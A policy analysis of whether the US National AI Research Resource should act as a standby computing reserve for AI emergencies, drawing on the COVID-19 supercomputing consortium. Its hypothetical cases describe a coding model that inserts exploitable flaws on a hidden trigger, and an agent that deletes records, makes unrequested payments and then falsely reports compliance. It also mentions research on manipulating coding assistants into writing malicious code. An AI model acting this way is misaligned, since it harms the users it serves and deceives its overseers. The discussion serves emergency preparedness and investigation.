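# The US National AI Research Resource as Standby Computing and Expertise for AI Emergencies

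## What the National AI Research Resource is, and what an AI emergency would ask of it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing, data, AI models and technical help for researchers and educators in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research in science and engineering, leads it with other agencies and a group of companies and nonprofits. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. A professor who wants to train a model on hospital scans, but whose university has no suitable computer, can apply to NAIRR for free time on one.

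NAIRR might also serve the government as a reserve when an AI system fails dangerously, because it includes fast computers, access to commercial AI models and people who know how to use both. NSF has not given it that role. The idea is based on these resources, on how other shared computers were used in past crises, and on one passage in the plan that led to NAIRR.

### Origins

Congress took the first step toward NAIRR in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The Act ordered a study but did not create the resource. It required the director of NSF, working with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to set up a task force of 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They had to determine whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and how to build and sustain one. Under the U.S. Code's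 *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, NAIRR is "a system that provides researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" with computing, AI-ready data, educational tools and support. The task force had to consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, but the resource itself would serve researchers and students.

The NAIRR Task Force started work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The plan starts from the premise that much AI research needed computing power and data that few people outside large technology companies and wealthy universities could get. It proposed a federation in which one agency (a majority of members preferred NSF) would act as the administrative home, an "operating entity" outside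 government would manage the resource from day to day, and separate providers would supply the machines.

In its discussion of staffing, the NAIRR Task Force recommended that the leaders of the operating entity control 5 to 10 percent of total resources for discretionary allocations, which they could use in emergencies or for other "urgent or atypical needs". Its example was COVID-19 research, in which scientists use computers to study an outside problem, and the passage does not mention a failing AI system. The recommendation does not bind NSF or the providers.

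President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot (NSF 2024). The pilot opened in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 non-governmental partners, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. In September 2025, NSF opened a competition for a longer-term operator with *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The winner, made public on September 1, 2026, was the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego. The center received a five-year award and leads the NAIRR Operations Center in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Frank Würthwein directs both the San Diego center and the new operations center.

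As of mid-2026, NAIRR had no statute of its own. Lawmakers first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent, in July 2023, and four senators from both parties reintroduced it on April 29, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send its version to the full House.

### Goals, partners and projects

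NSF gives NAIRR four goals:

- speed up discovery and invention, both in AI itself and in the fields that use it;
- enlarge the AI workforce and prepare new researchers and teachers for it;
- provide more first-rate AI resources from government and companies, connect them better and get more people using them;
- advance AI interpretability, security and trust.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Of NAIRR's official goals, this is the closest to emergency work, because finding out why a model misbehaved requires the same methods. But it is a research goal and doesn't oblige NAIRR to answer anyone by a deadline.

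NSF lists 13 other federal agencies as taking part, although it gave the number as 14 in its 2025 call for bids. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead NAIRR Secure, the branch for research on sensitive data. The Department of Energy also promised time on its Summit supercomputer and access to its AI testbeds. By January 2026 the list of pilot resources included the testbed at Argonne National Laboratory but not Summit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology offers expertise in testing AI systems and managing their risks. The Department of Defense helps manage and allocate computing, and DARPA, its research agency, supplies open-source tools for checking autonomous systems and for making models robust against attack. The Food and Drug Administration provides methods for testing AI in medicine. NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration,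 the Geological Survey, the Patent and Trademark Office, and the departments of Agriculture, Education and Veterans Affairs mostly contribute data or expertise. Another 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations committed resources during the pilot, mainly computing credits, software, access to models and staff time.

NSF reported over 800 research projects in its September 2026 announcement, while Bruch gives approximately 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years. The difference is probably because Bruch's count includes educators. The programme has grown fast by either count, since NSF counted just over 400 teams and educators after the first 18 months.

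### How a request becomes time on a machine

An allocation is a grant of computing time or service credits to a named project for a set period. Applicants ordinarily start by submitting a proposal of no more than three pages through the pilot's website. In it, they describe their scientific goal, estimate the computing and storage they need, say what technical support they want, and show that their team can do the work.

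Applicants have to show how they calculated their estimate. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, reproduce a sample they rate as excellent. Its applicants know from earlier work that one training run takes about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI research, and they expect to need around 200 runs. They ask for 50,000 GPU-hours on a machine at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel accelerators in San Diego, so that they can do the two halves of the work at the same time.

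Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists federal agencies among these, so an agency facing an AI problem could in principle use the same application form as a professor.

Reviews take place about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. At least two reviewers check whether each proposal fits the programme's focus areas, the team is ready to start, the method is feasible, and the estimate is sound. Successful proposals go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider. The committee assigns each project a machine or service, and it can change the amount or choose a different machine from the one the applicants requested. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources may also ask to stay hidden from the non-government partners.

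*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path and gives three months as the outer limit for an answer. According to the NAIRR Pilot, decisions typically come sooner, and a request that arrives by the 15th gets one by the end of the following month. The provider then needs one to three weeks to add the new users to its system. A team that applied on January 15 could therefore expect an answer by the end of February and start work in the first three weeks of March, seven to nine weeks after applying. At the slow end of the published ranges, the wait is about 16 weeks.

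There are four types of allocation.

| Type | Purpose | Usual length | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Most research projects | Up to 12 months | Monthly review, answer within 3 months, then 1–3 weeks to get started |
| Start-up | Trying out one resource, often before a larger request | Up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks |
| Classroom | University courses and short training | Up to 12 months | Similar to research |
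| Deep partnership | Close work with a company or other provider on chosen topics | Varies | Varies |

A project that runs short can ask for a supplement through a similar process, and Michael and Middelkoop mention an accelerated review for one class of follow-on award. During the first call, in January 2024, reviewers considered proposals every two weeks rather than monthly, according to the San Diego center (SDSC 2024). The monthly schedule is an administrative choice that NSF and its partners could change.

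Users take on obligations too. The public website lists the lead researcher's name, institution and abstract, along with the resources received. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own staff, states that all results must be open and publishable, and that applicants owe short updates after one month and six months and a final report. The pilot doesn't pay for research staff, so teams need their own funding for salaries. These terms are sensible for publicly supported science, but they would suit an investigation badly if publishing the details too early could show attackers how to exploit a fault.

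### Who oversees, who coordinates and who runs the machines

NSF oversees NAIRR through a small management office within its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. Partner agencies may take part in that office and can influence the programme's direction through a steering committee.

As NAIRR's coordinator, the operations center builds and runs the national web portal, supports and trains users, keeps in touch with providers, and brings together data, models and tools so that researchers can find them in one place. Under NSF's call for bids, the center may not use the award to carry out its own research projects, acquire or operate the hardware that researchers compute on, or run competitions to choose which resources join NAIRR. The duties NSF listed do not include emergency work or anything like the discretionary share of computing that the task force proposed in 2023.

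The resource providers, which include universities, a national laboratory and commercial cloud companies, own and run the machines. The two institutions behind the operations center are also providers. The San Diego center runs the Expanse and Voyager computers, and the Texas center runs Vista, Frontera and Lonestar6, all outside the operations center's award. As director of the operations center, Würthwein has no authority over other providers' computers, such as those at Purdue and in Pittsburgh.

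For now, a fourth group, the pilot's own operating teams, still manages requests, reviews and user support. NSF wants the center to take over the website and present a plan for the allocation work within 12 months of the award. The full handover is due at 24 months, around September 2028. If an AI emergency happened before then, the transfer of responsibility for allocations would still be under way.

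### What an AI emergency is

For a standby reserve, an AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and officials need technical answers within hours or days. A hiring model that has quietly disadvantaged some applicants for years does serious harm, but it does not qualify because researchers can study it at an ordinary pace. A pandemic in which scientists use AI to look for drugs does not qualify either, because the harm comes from a virus. In an AI emergency, investigators have to examine the AI system itself.

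That examination breaks down into four jobs, which need different things from a reserve.

To find out what the model did, investigators have to establish which version was running, what instructions and inputs it received, what tools it could use (such as a web browser or a company's payment system) and what it produced. They also have to rule out other explanations, such as a human intruder, a fault in the surrounding software or a copy that someone had tampered with. Most of the evidence is in logs held by whoever was operating the model. This work takes little computing, but it requires access to records and people who can read them.

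They then have to reproduce the failure by running the same model on the same inputs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and a single run is weak evidence. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*p* runs. A failure that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 runs, which is manageable. The number can become much larger if nobody knows what triggers the failure, because the investigators must then test many kinds of input, each many times.

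To examine the model's internals, a researcher records the numerical activity inside the model as it handles an input that triggers the failure, compares this with its activity on a harmless input, and looks for the parts that differ. She can then suppress or alter those parts and see whether the behaviour changes. For this she needs either the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a service that lets her examine and alter the internals of a running copy. NAIRR already supports work of this kind. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses the DeltaAI cluster in Illinois to let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models.

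Finally, somebody has to test a remedy, which could be a filter on inputs, a change to the model's instructions, further training or a return to an older version. The testers must check that the failure has gone, that it does not come back when someone rewords the trigger, and that the model still does its normal work. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for inputs like those they tried. That rate is far too high for a system that handles millions of requests a day, so confirming a remedy can take more computing than finding the fault did.

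### Two hypothetical cases

How much of this NAIRR could do depends heavily on who holds the model. Two hypothetical cases show the range. In both, officials learn of the problem at 9 a.m. on a Monday and want to know within 72 hours what triggers the behaviour, how far it has spread, whether people should stop using the model, and whether a fix works. A start-up request, the quickest ordinary way to get access to NAIRR, allows up to two weeks for review alone.

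Case A concerns an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Thousands of companies, several hospital groups and some public agencies run copies of it on their own computers to help write software. A security researcher discovers that when a certain kind of comment appears in a program, the model adds a flaw that an intruder could exploit. Nobody had noticed because the model's code is otherwise good. The scenario has some basis in research. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers to build MalInstructCoder, which tests whether an attacker can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looks normal. NSF reports that the team uncovered a new security risk, though this was a research project with no urgent deadline.

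In case A, investigators can download the weights on Monday morning without anyone's permission and, if they have a big enough machine and the right people, start reproducing the failure the same day. The logs are harder to collect because they are scattered among thousands of users, many of whom will have kept none. Nobody can switch the model off, so any remedy has to reach people who run their own, sometimes modified, copies and may never hear that there is a problem.

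Case B concerns a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer's own service. The developer contributes to NAIRR. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI among NAIRR's model services for January 2026, but the company in case B is neither. Its model acts for customers inside their business accounts. After an update, the model begins to delete records and make payments that no one requested, then reports that it has done exactly what the customer asked. The company can withdraw the model within minutes. It also has nearly everything an investigator would want: the logs, the weights, the earlier versions and the engineers who made the update.

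Outsiders can send the model test inputs for as long as the company keeps it running for them, but they can do little more without the company's help, because the ordinary service for a closed model doesn't let them see its weights. The officials in case B therefore need the company's cooperation to check independently its account of what went wrong. Under NAIRR's ordinary procedure, if an outside team asked for computing to investigate, the company, as a resource provider, would also have a representative on the committee that matches the request to a machine. The team could ask to stay hidden from the company, but only if it requested government-funded resources alone.

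## The case for making it a standby reserve

The case for giving NAIRR a standby role is that officials in a crisis need computing, data and experts at the same time, and research institutions already have all three. A single place to apply, with one review process, puts them to use quickly. The government should therefore write the rules for calling on them before a crisis begins.

Federal science officials and their industry partners developed this argument after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, with disease and natural disasters in mind. No published proposal seems to apply it to NAIRR and AI emergencies. *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, comes closest. It supports making NAIRR permanent and asks the administration to fund it adequately and make AI explainability a research priority, but these requests concern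 research rather than emergency duty. The case for using NAIRR as a standby reserve is therefore an argument by analogy, and it depends on how closely an AI emergency resembles a disease outbreak or natural disaster.

### The argument step by step

Responders can do little with computing power, data or expertise alone. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper on the lessons of COVID-19, ranks clean, current data as an even more basic need than computing power, and calls for keeping experts in software, data and machines on call. An AI emergency has similar requirements. A team with a supercomputer but no access to the model can't reproduce the failure, and a team with both still needs somebody who can interpret the model's internal activity. No agency could buy a large computer, install it and hire the staff within 72 hours.

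Universities, national laboratories and cloud companies already own such machines and employ people to run them. Daily use is an advantage for a reserve because AI chips age quickly, software on idle machines falls out of date, and staff learn a machine's faults by running it. Some of NAIRR's users also practise the skills an investigation would require, such as tracing a language model's internal computations or tricking a coding assistant into writing unsafe programs.

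A single application process saves time for both investigators and computer centres. Without one, an investigator has to find out which centres can help and apply to each, and every centre has to review the request separately. NAIRR already has a common application form, a pool of reviewers and a committee that matches projects to machines. Its ordinary schedule is far too slow for an emergency, but supporters can argue that speeding up an existing process is easier than inventing one under pressure.

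Officials can also settle many time-consuming questions in advance, such as who may declare an emergency, which machines take part, who checks requests, what investigators must keep secret and when the emergency use ends. *Everywhere & Nowhere* (2024), a call to action addressed to specialists in high-performance computing, describes the aim as a ready reserve with its policies, processes and agreements already in place. This preparation would address known weaknesses. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found significant national gaps in 2023 in planning, organisation, equipment, training, exercises, capacity and coordination. Those gaps concern emergencies in general, so they would also affect the response to AI emergencies.

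### How the COVID-19 consortium formed

The main precedent is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the consortium by eight members of its executive committee.

In early March 2020, computer centres and companies were offering help, each on its own terms, and a biologist who needed computing time had to find the offers one by one. On March 5, NSF invited COVID-19 researchers to use the supercomputers it funded, including Frontera in Texas. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute opened its AiMOS machine, and Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute. The Department of Energy's computing centres had begun screening drugs and studying the virus's structure.

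IBM and others in the field began exploring a joint effort on March 11 and 12. On March 17 Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, took the idea to Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer at the White House. Manish Parashar, who ran NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (which now oversees NAIRR), recommended that the group use an existing application system instead of building one. NSF already funded XSEDE, a programme that shared supercomputers among researchers, and XSEDE's software handled nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year.

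John Towns, who led XSEDE, and his team had a complete process for submitting and reviewing proposals ready by Sunday, March 22, the day the president announced the consortium. The website opened on March 23, the first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26, about two weeks after the first discussions. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by April 15 and 100 by May 9.

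The founding members did all this without formal legal agreements. They accepted a simple statement of intent, under which each would provide computing and expertise for free, take part at its own risk, accept no liability to the others, and not try to influence or restrict them.

Each proposal went through two committees. Scientific reviewers considered its potential benefit for the COVID-19 response, the feasibility of the method, the need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the estimate of computing time. A matching committee representing the organisations that supplied the computers then chose a machine. Researchers still had to complete the machine owner's usual approval process and sign its agreement. The organisers had expected this step to be slow, but the owners gave these requests priority and typically finished in a day or two. NAIRR's providers usually take one to three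 weeks for the same step.

The founding members' computers had a combined speed of over 300 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second). Within several months the consortium had 43 members in the United States and abroad, with over 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs. Both institutions behind NAIRR's operations center, in San Diego and Austin, were members, so the people who coordinate NAIRR work in organisations that have done this once before.

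By October 2021 the consortium had reviewed over 180 proposals and had over 100 projects running or complete, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a federal plan for a permanent successor. Brase and colleagues give later totals of over 200 proposals and over 115 projects, so somewhat more than half of the proposals received computing time. The consortium had no fixed end. In Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024), former participants recalled that applications dwindled and the consortium gradually scaled down.

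Rules should be written in advance partly because some emergencies leave far less time than a pandemic. Volunteers put a supercomputing alliance together in two weeks with no contracts, which a sceptic could take as evidence against the fourth step of the argument. But a pandemic lasts for years, so a two-week delay used up only a small part of the period in which research could help. The officials in cases A and B have 72 hours. Even the consortium's two days between first proposal and first project would leave them one day for the investigation.

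The consortium's founders also had favourable conditions. The National Science and Technology Council attributes their speed largely to existing investments and a shared sense of urgency. In March 2020, laboratory directors already knew that the virus mattered. Providers might be less willing to help if a coding model had inserted hidden flaws into thousands of programs but no intruder had yet exploited them. Officials would then have to rely on commitments that providers had made earlier.

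### What its projects achieved

Some of the consortium's projects got as far as laboratory tests, regulators and health departments. Jeremy Smith's team at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville used the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to predict which compounds might block the virus's proteins. Laboratory tests then identified several new inhibitors, as well as three approved drugs that reduced the live virus's infectivity. Two of the compounds had entered clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote their account. In the COVID-19 Moonshot project, the company PostEra collected over 300 laboratory results on compounds that volunteers had suggested, and 20 of the compounds showed potency against the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce.

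At Duke University, Amanda Randles and her team modelled airflow through a ventilator shared by patients whose lungs differed in resistance. Computing time from Microsoft let them apply to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation. John Davis at the University of California San Diego used the San Diego center's computers to model transmission in several counties. The California health department's website published the model's forecasts of hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths.

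By the end of 2021 the projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. These totals don't show how many infections or deaths the projects prevented. Some of the work would probably have gone ahead anyway, because NSF, the Department of Energy and several companies had offered computing before the consortium existed. The members' machines had a combined capacity of 600 petaflops, but the organisers lacked central data on how much computing the projects used because they had no time to connect the machines to a common accounting system.

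Brase and colleagues organised the consortium and had reason to present it favourably, but they describe its direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as mixed. Basic scientists and drug designers, who already knew how to use supercomputers, responded quickly and did well. Projects on patient care had the most direct route to saving lives but were less successful. The organisers suggest that these teams had less experience with large computers, could not get or freely use enough patient data, and had weak links to hospitals and emergency agencies.

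The consortium's experience strongly supports the third step of the argument, since a shared portal put researchers on machines within days. It is much weaker evidence that the extra computing will change how an emergency turns out. It also suggests that a reserve needs, besides computing, working relationships with the people who hold the evidence and those who will act on the results.

### The blueprint for a permanent reserve

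In December 2020 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked in the Federal Register (2020) for ideas about a National Strategic Computing Reserve. It received only seven responses, including ones from the consortium's own executive committee, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published its blueprint for the reserve in October 2021.

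The Council modeled the reserve on the United States Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and crews that carry goods in peacetime and that the military can call on in war. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet works similarly with civilian aircraft. Under the blueprint, universities, agencies, companies and nonprofits would commit computers, software, data and experts to the reserve. They would keep serving their usual users until the government activated the reserve.

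Before a crisis, the staff of a permanent program office would recruit providers, negotiate agreements, prepare scenarios, and write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. When an event met the criteria, they would start the approval process. They could also request activation for a crisis nobody had planned for. A separate federal body would decide whether to activate the reserve. It would also approve the policies for activation and allocation, coordinate the agencies, and check that the reserve complied with the law and protected private data. A board of stakeholders would periodically review the whole arrangement.

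Once the reserve was active, researchers would submit proposals much as they did in 2020. They would have to show that they were ready to start, explain how success would affect the crisis, list the resources they needed, and plan how to release their results, data and code. A rapid matching process would pair each request with a suitable machine, and specialists would help new users get started. After the crisis, the program office would return the machines to normal use and record the lessons.

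The Council also called for at least one exercise a year to test the software and the connections between sites, and to introduce computer centre staff to the people they would work with in a crisis, such as epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and emergency managers. This would address a weakness of the consortium, whose organisers believed it could have done more for patients if they had worked earlier with the National Institutes of Health, FEMA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

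Providers would have to make firmer promises than they made in 2020. The Council proposed that the government could pay for extra capacity in federally funded machines, which would do ordinary agency work in normal times. In return, providers would commit a much larger fraction of their machines and support staff during an emergency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had gone further in its response to the Council, arguing that providers should not be able to opt out when their resources matched a need.

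Much of this design would transfer easily to NAIRR, which has the providers, the application form and the matching committee. NAIRR lacks the activation criteria, the exercises and a body to approve emergency use.

### From the blueprint to a pilot office

The federal government has since set up a pilot program office for the reserve within NITRD, the program through which federal agencies coordinate their research on computing and networks. By April 2025, NITRD listed Ann Schwartz as the office's program manager. The office's members are the Department of Defense and the Army, the Department of Energy and its Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health, NSF, and NITRD's own coordination office. They do not include CISA, which handles cyberattacks, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has expertise in testing AI systems.

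The pilot office takes as its model the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's store of medicines and medical supplies, and aims to have resources in position and access rules approved beforehand. The blueprint's older comparison, to merchant ships that do commercial work between wars, suits NAIRR better than a stockpile kept in storage, because NAIRR's machines are busy and nobody has proposed leaving them idle.

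Progress on the reserve has been slow. In June 2024 the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) still described it as something officials had "envisioned". The report's section on partnerships mentions both the reserve and the NAIRR pilot but does not connect them. According to Cohen and Patel, the reserve was not yet operational at the time of a tabletop exercise that August. According to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), its final scope was still open in March 2025.

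NITRD, the Department of Energy and NSF hosted the DECIDE workshop on March 4 and 5, 2025, to discuss how computing could support urgent, high-stakes decisions. Participants came from federal agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google. One subject was urgent computing, in which a result is useful only if it arrives before someone has to decide, so a team may have to accept a rougher answer to get one in time.

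The workshop's report, published in June 2025, found a "clear need" to create the reserve. It proposed regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, with standing teams funded by awards lasting several years. The exercises would test whether the right models and tools were in the right places, and whether a response was feasible in the time available, which might range from 10 minutes to three months depending on the crisis. The participants also recommended a coordinating entity, such as a consortium or a center of excellence, to run the exercises, set priorities and make sure different groups' tools worked together.

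Emergency work is not among the duties of NAIRR's operations center, which might otherwise be a candidate for that role. The workshop took place six months before NSF opened the competition to run the center.

In February 2026, NITRD's page for the pilot office listed no activity after the workshop and no machines, contracts or activation criteria. The reserve was also absent from the brief for the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*. NSF commissioned this study of its computing strategy, and the study committee published its findings in 2026. The brief covers nine subjects, including partnerships with other agencies, commercial clouds and the workforce, but none concerns emergencies.

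Supporters of a standby role for NAIRR can cite this record as a reason to build on an existing programme. It can also be a warning, because officials had a detailed plan, a recent success and several interested agencies, yet after more than four years they had a pilot office but, as far as the public record shows, no working reserve. NAIRR would face some of the same obstacles.

The case also comes from a fairly small group of people. Parashar helped create the consortium, write the blueprint, record the consortium's history and organise the DECIDE workshop. His experience is valuable, but the four sources aren't four independent judgements.

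### Which crises the plans name

The National Science and Technology Council's blueprint lists hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble as emergencies for the reserve. The consortium accepted only publishable research, so the Council also wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work in areas such as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure protection, disaster relief and defence. Participants in the DECIDE workshop gave cyberattacks, pandemics, extreme weather and infrastructure failures as their main examples, and also discussed volcanic eruptions and broken supply chains.

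Neither list includes the failure of an AI system. AI appears as a tool for responders, who might use it to predict the spread of a fire or decide where to send supplies. The workshop's participants worried that officials would distrust advice from an AI system whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and called for research on making such systems explainable. That research could also help people investigate a failing model, though the participants didn't call for it for that purpose.

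Cybersecurity is the closest heading. Case A, in which a coding model adds flaws that intruders can exploit, would fit under it fairly easily. Case B is harder to place because it might not involve an attacker, so officials would have to argue that it was an infrastructure failure or a new kind of crisis. The blueprint's process for unplanned crises would let them make that argument, but only after the emergency had begun.

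### How far the analogy holds

Scientists shared the coronavirus's genetic sequence and protein structures, so anyone with the right training could study it. A team in Tennessee and a team in Michigan could work on the same virus without asking permission. The investigators in case A are in much the same position. They can divide the possible triggers among themselves and check one another's results. A reserve that gave ten teams computing time on Monday afternoon would do for them what the consortium did for virologists.

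In case B, the company controls access to the model, and more computing would not give outside teams access to its weights or logs. The consortium had a similar problem with patient data. Its projects made less progress where hospitals held the essential records and rules restricted their use, and the members' 600 petaflops did not solve that problem. Its record on patient care may therefore be a better guide to case B than its successes in drug design.

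The National Science and Technology Council's blueprint offers a partial answer. It gives the reserve the job of developing secure ways to make important proprietary data available in a crisis. Officials could apply the same idea to a closed model. A developer might agree in advance to let a small, approved team examine a failing model on the company's own computers, under rules that protected its trade secrets. But the developer could refuse, since a model's weights may be the most valuable thing it owns.

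None of the consortium's members had made the virus, so none stood to lose money or face a lawsuit over what the researchers found. In case B, however, the company under investigation would also be a contributor to NAIRR.

Pandemic research also split easily into many separate topics. Over a hundred teams could work on drugs, masks, ventilators and hospital beds with little contact, and a project that took six months could still be useful. An AI emergency might need only a few teams, working closely together under one plan. They would have to share results every few hours and stop a line of inquiry as soon as another team had ruled it out. The consortium had little need for such close coordination, so its success is no evidence that a network of research computers could provide it.

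The analogy is therefore fairly strong when the model is open-weight and the investigation can use many people. For a closed model, an agreement on access matters more than extra computing.

### Three degrees of standby

A proposal to make NAIRR a standby reserve could mean any of three arrangements, which would cost researchers very different amounts.

| Degree | In ordinary times | In an AI emergency |
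|---|---|---|
| Preparation only | Providers agree on contacts, forms and access rules, and hold exercises. Researchers keep all the computing. | NSF asks the providers to volunteer time. |
| Reserved share | Providers keep a fixed part of each machine free, or fill it with work that they can interrupt. | Investigators take over that part at once. |
| Full redirection | Providers promise to hand over most or all of a machine if officials call for it. | Ordinary work on the machine stops until the emergency ends. |

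With preparation, NAIRR could repeat the methods of 2020 without spending two weeks improvising. It could keep a list of people who know how to examine a model's internals, a short emergency form, and software that teams had already tested on several machines. It could also negotiate access to closed models, which would help more in case B than any amount of reserved hardware. The weakness is that providers could refuse when asked, or take days to free up capacity.

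A reserved share would remove most of that uncertainty. The NAIRR Task Force wanted 5 to 10 percent set aside for discretionary use, which would have been a small share of this kind. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that agencies would need 20 percent more capacity than usual for a computing reserve. Between emergencies, providers could give the reserved share to researchers whose programs save their progress regularly, and stop those programs when an emergency began.

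Suppose that NAIRR's providers had a suitable pool of 1,000 GPUs, and that one test conversation with the model in case A occupied eight of them for a minute. The 3,000 runs needed to catch a one-in-1,000 failure would use 400 GPU-hours. With 5 percent of the pool for the full 72 hours, investigators would have 3,600 GPU-hours, enough to test nine possible triggers with 3,000 runs each. A 20 percent share would be enough for 36 triggers, and the whole pool for 180. The real numbers would depend on the model and the machines, but a modest share could be enough for a team that already has good ideas about where to look.

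Full redirection would help most when investigators have no idea what triggers the failure and must search widely. It would also harm other work the most, and even the partial shift to pandemic research in 2020 delayed other scientific projects. Some questions would still take too long to answer. The team in this example would need about 3 million runs, or 400,000 GPU-hours, to show with 95 percent confidence that a remedy had brought the failure rate below one in a million. That would occupy all 1,000 GPUs for nearly 17 days, so officials would have to decide whether to trust the remedy long before the tests finished.

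## The case for keeping it for research and placing emergency work elsewhere

The case against a standby role has two premises. First, NSF meant NAIRR for researchers who lack their own computing, so diverting it would harm them. Second, other bodies are better placed to investigate a failing model, chiefly the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the Energy Department's laboratories and the companies that own the models. Nobody has formally proposed an emergency role for NAIRR, so nobody seems to have opposed one in print. The case therefore draws on NAIRR's founding plan, the government's account of 2020 and a recent debate about who should test advanced AI.

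### Who loses computing time

The NAIRR Task Force wanted the resource to serve people at universities, nonprofits, start-ups and small businesses. It argued that when only rich organisations can do AI research, the field loses ideas as well as people. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* cites NSF figures that put NAIRR's reach at 6,000 students and over 600 research teams, spread across every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

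A wealthy laboratory that loses its place on a NAIRR machine for a month can rent time elsewhere, but a lecturer at a small college who has built a course around a classroom allocation probably can't, and the term won't be extended to make up for the lost time. Delays also cost research teams money, because they pay their staff while they wait.

The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged in its blueprint that the shift to pandemic work in 2020 had delayed other science and engineering projects, and it worried about the long-term effect on American competitiveness. The COVID-19 consortium also added significantly to the workloads of the people who set it up and ran it. In its comments on a permanent reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise listed the effect on providers' regular missions as a barrier to activating one.

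The Council gave no figures for delayed projects or lost hours, so the size of the harm is unknown. But its account is credible because it comes from officials who admired the consortium and wanted a permanent successor.

A reserved share of each machine, which supporters could propose instead of full redirection, would displace less research during an emergency but could displace more over a year if it sat idle the rest of the time. The pool of 1,000 GPUs imagined earlier can supply 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. A complete takeover for 72 hours would use 72,000 of them, or 0.8 percent. A 5 percent share left idle all year would take 438,000 GPU-hours from research, as much as a complete takeover lasting about 18 days. Reserving a share therefore displaces less research over a year only if providers fill it with work they can interrupt, or if the government pays for it as extra capacity,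 as the Council suggested.

The disruption to research also depends on how often emergencies occur. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". If officials took over the whole pool for 72 hours every month, they would use almost 10 percent of its annual computing, and long training runs would have to stop and restart each time.

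Reserving machines for emergencies would not relieve the staff, because the specialists who would set up investigators' accounts in the middle of the night also keep the machines running for everyone else. The Council's answer was a permanent program office, which would at least spare these specialists from having to invent procedures during an emergency.

The displacement argument is strong against using the resource in an open-ended emergency like the pandemic, and against keeping machines idle in reserve. It is weak against an arrangement limited to preparation, which takes almost no computing from anyone.

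### Independence from companies and agencies

Academics can criticise AI companies and government agencies partly because they work for neither. The Center for AI Policy makes this argument about companies. AI companies can afford to study why their models behave as they do, but their incentives often lead them to put new products first. Universities have better incentives but often lack the advanced chips the research requires, and NAIRR supplies some of them.

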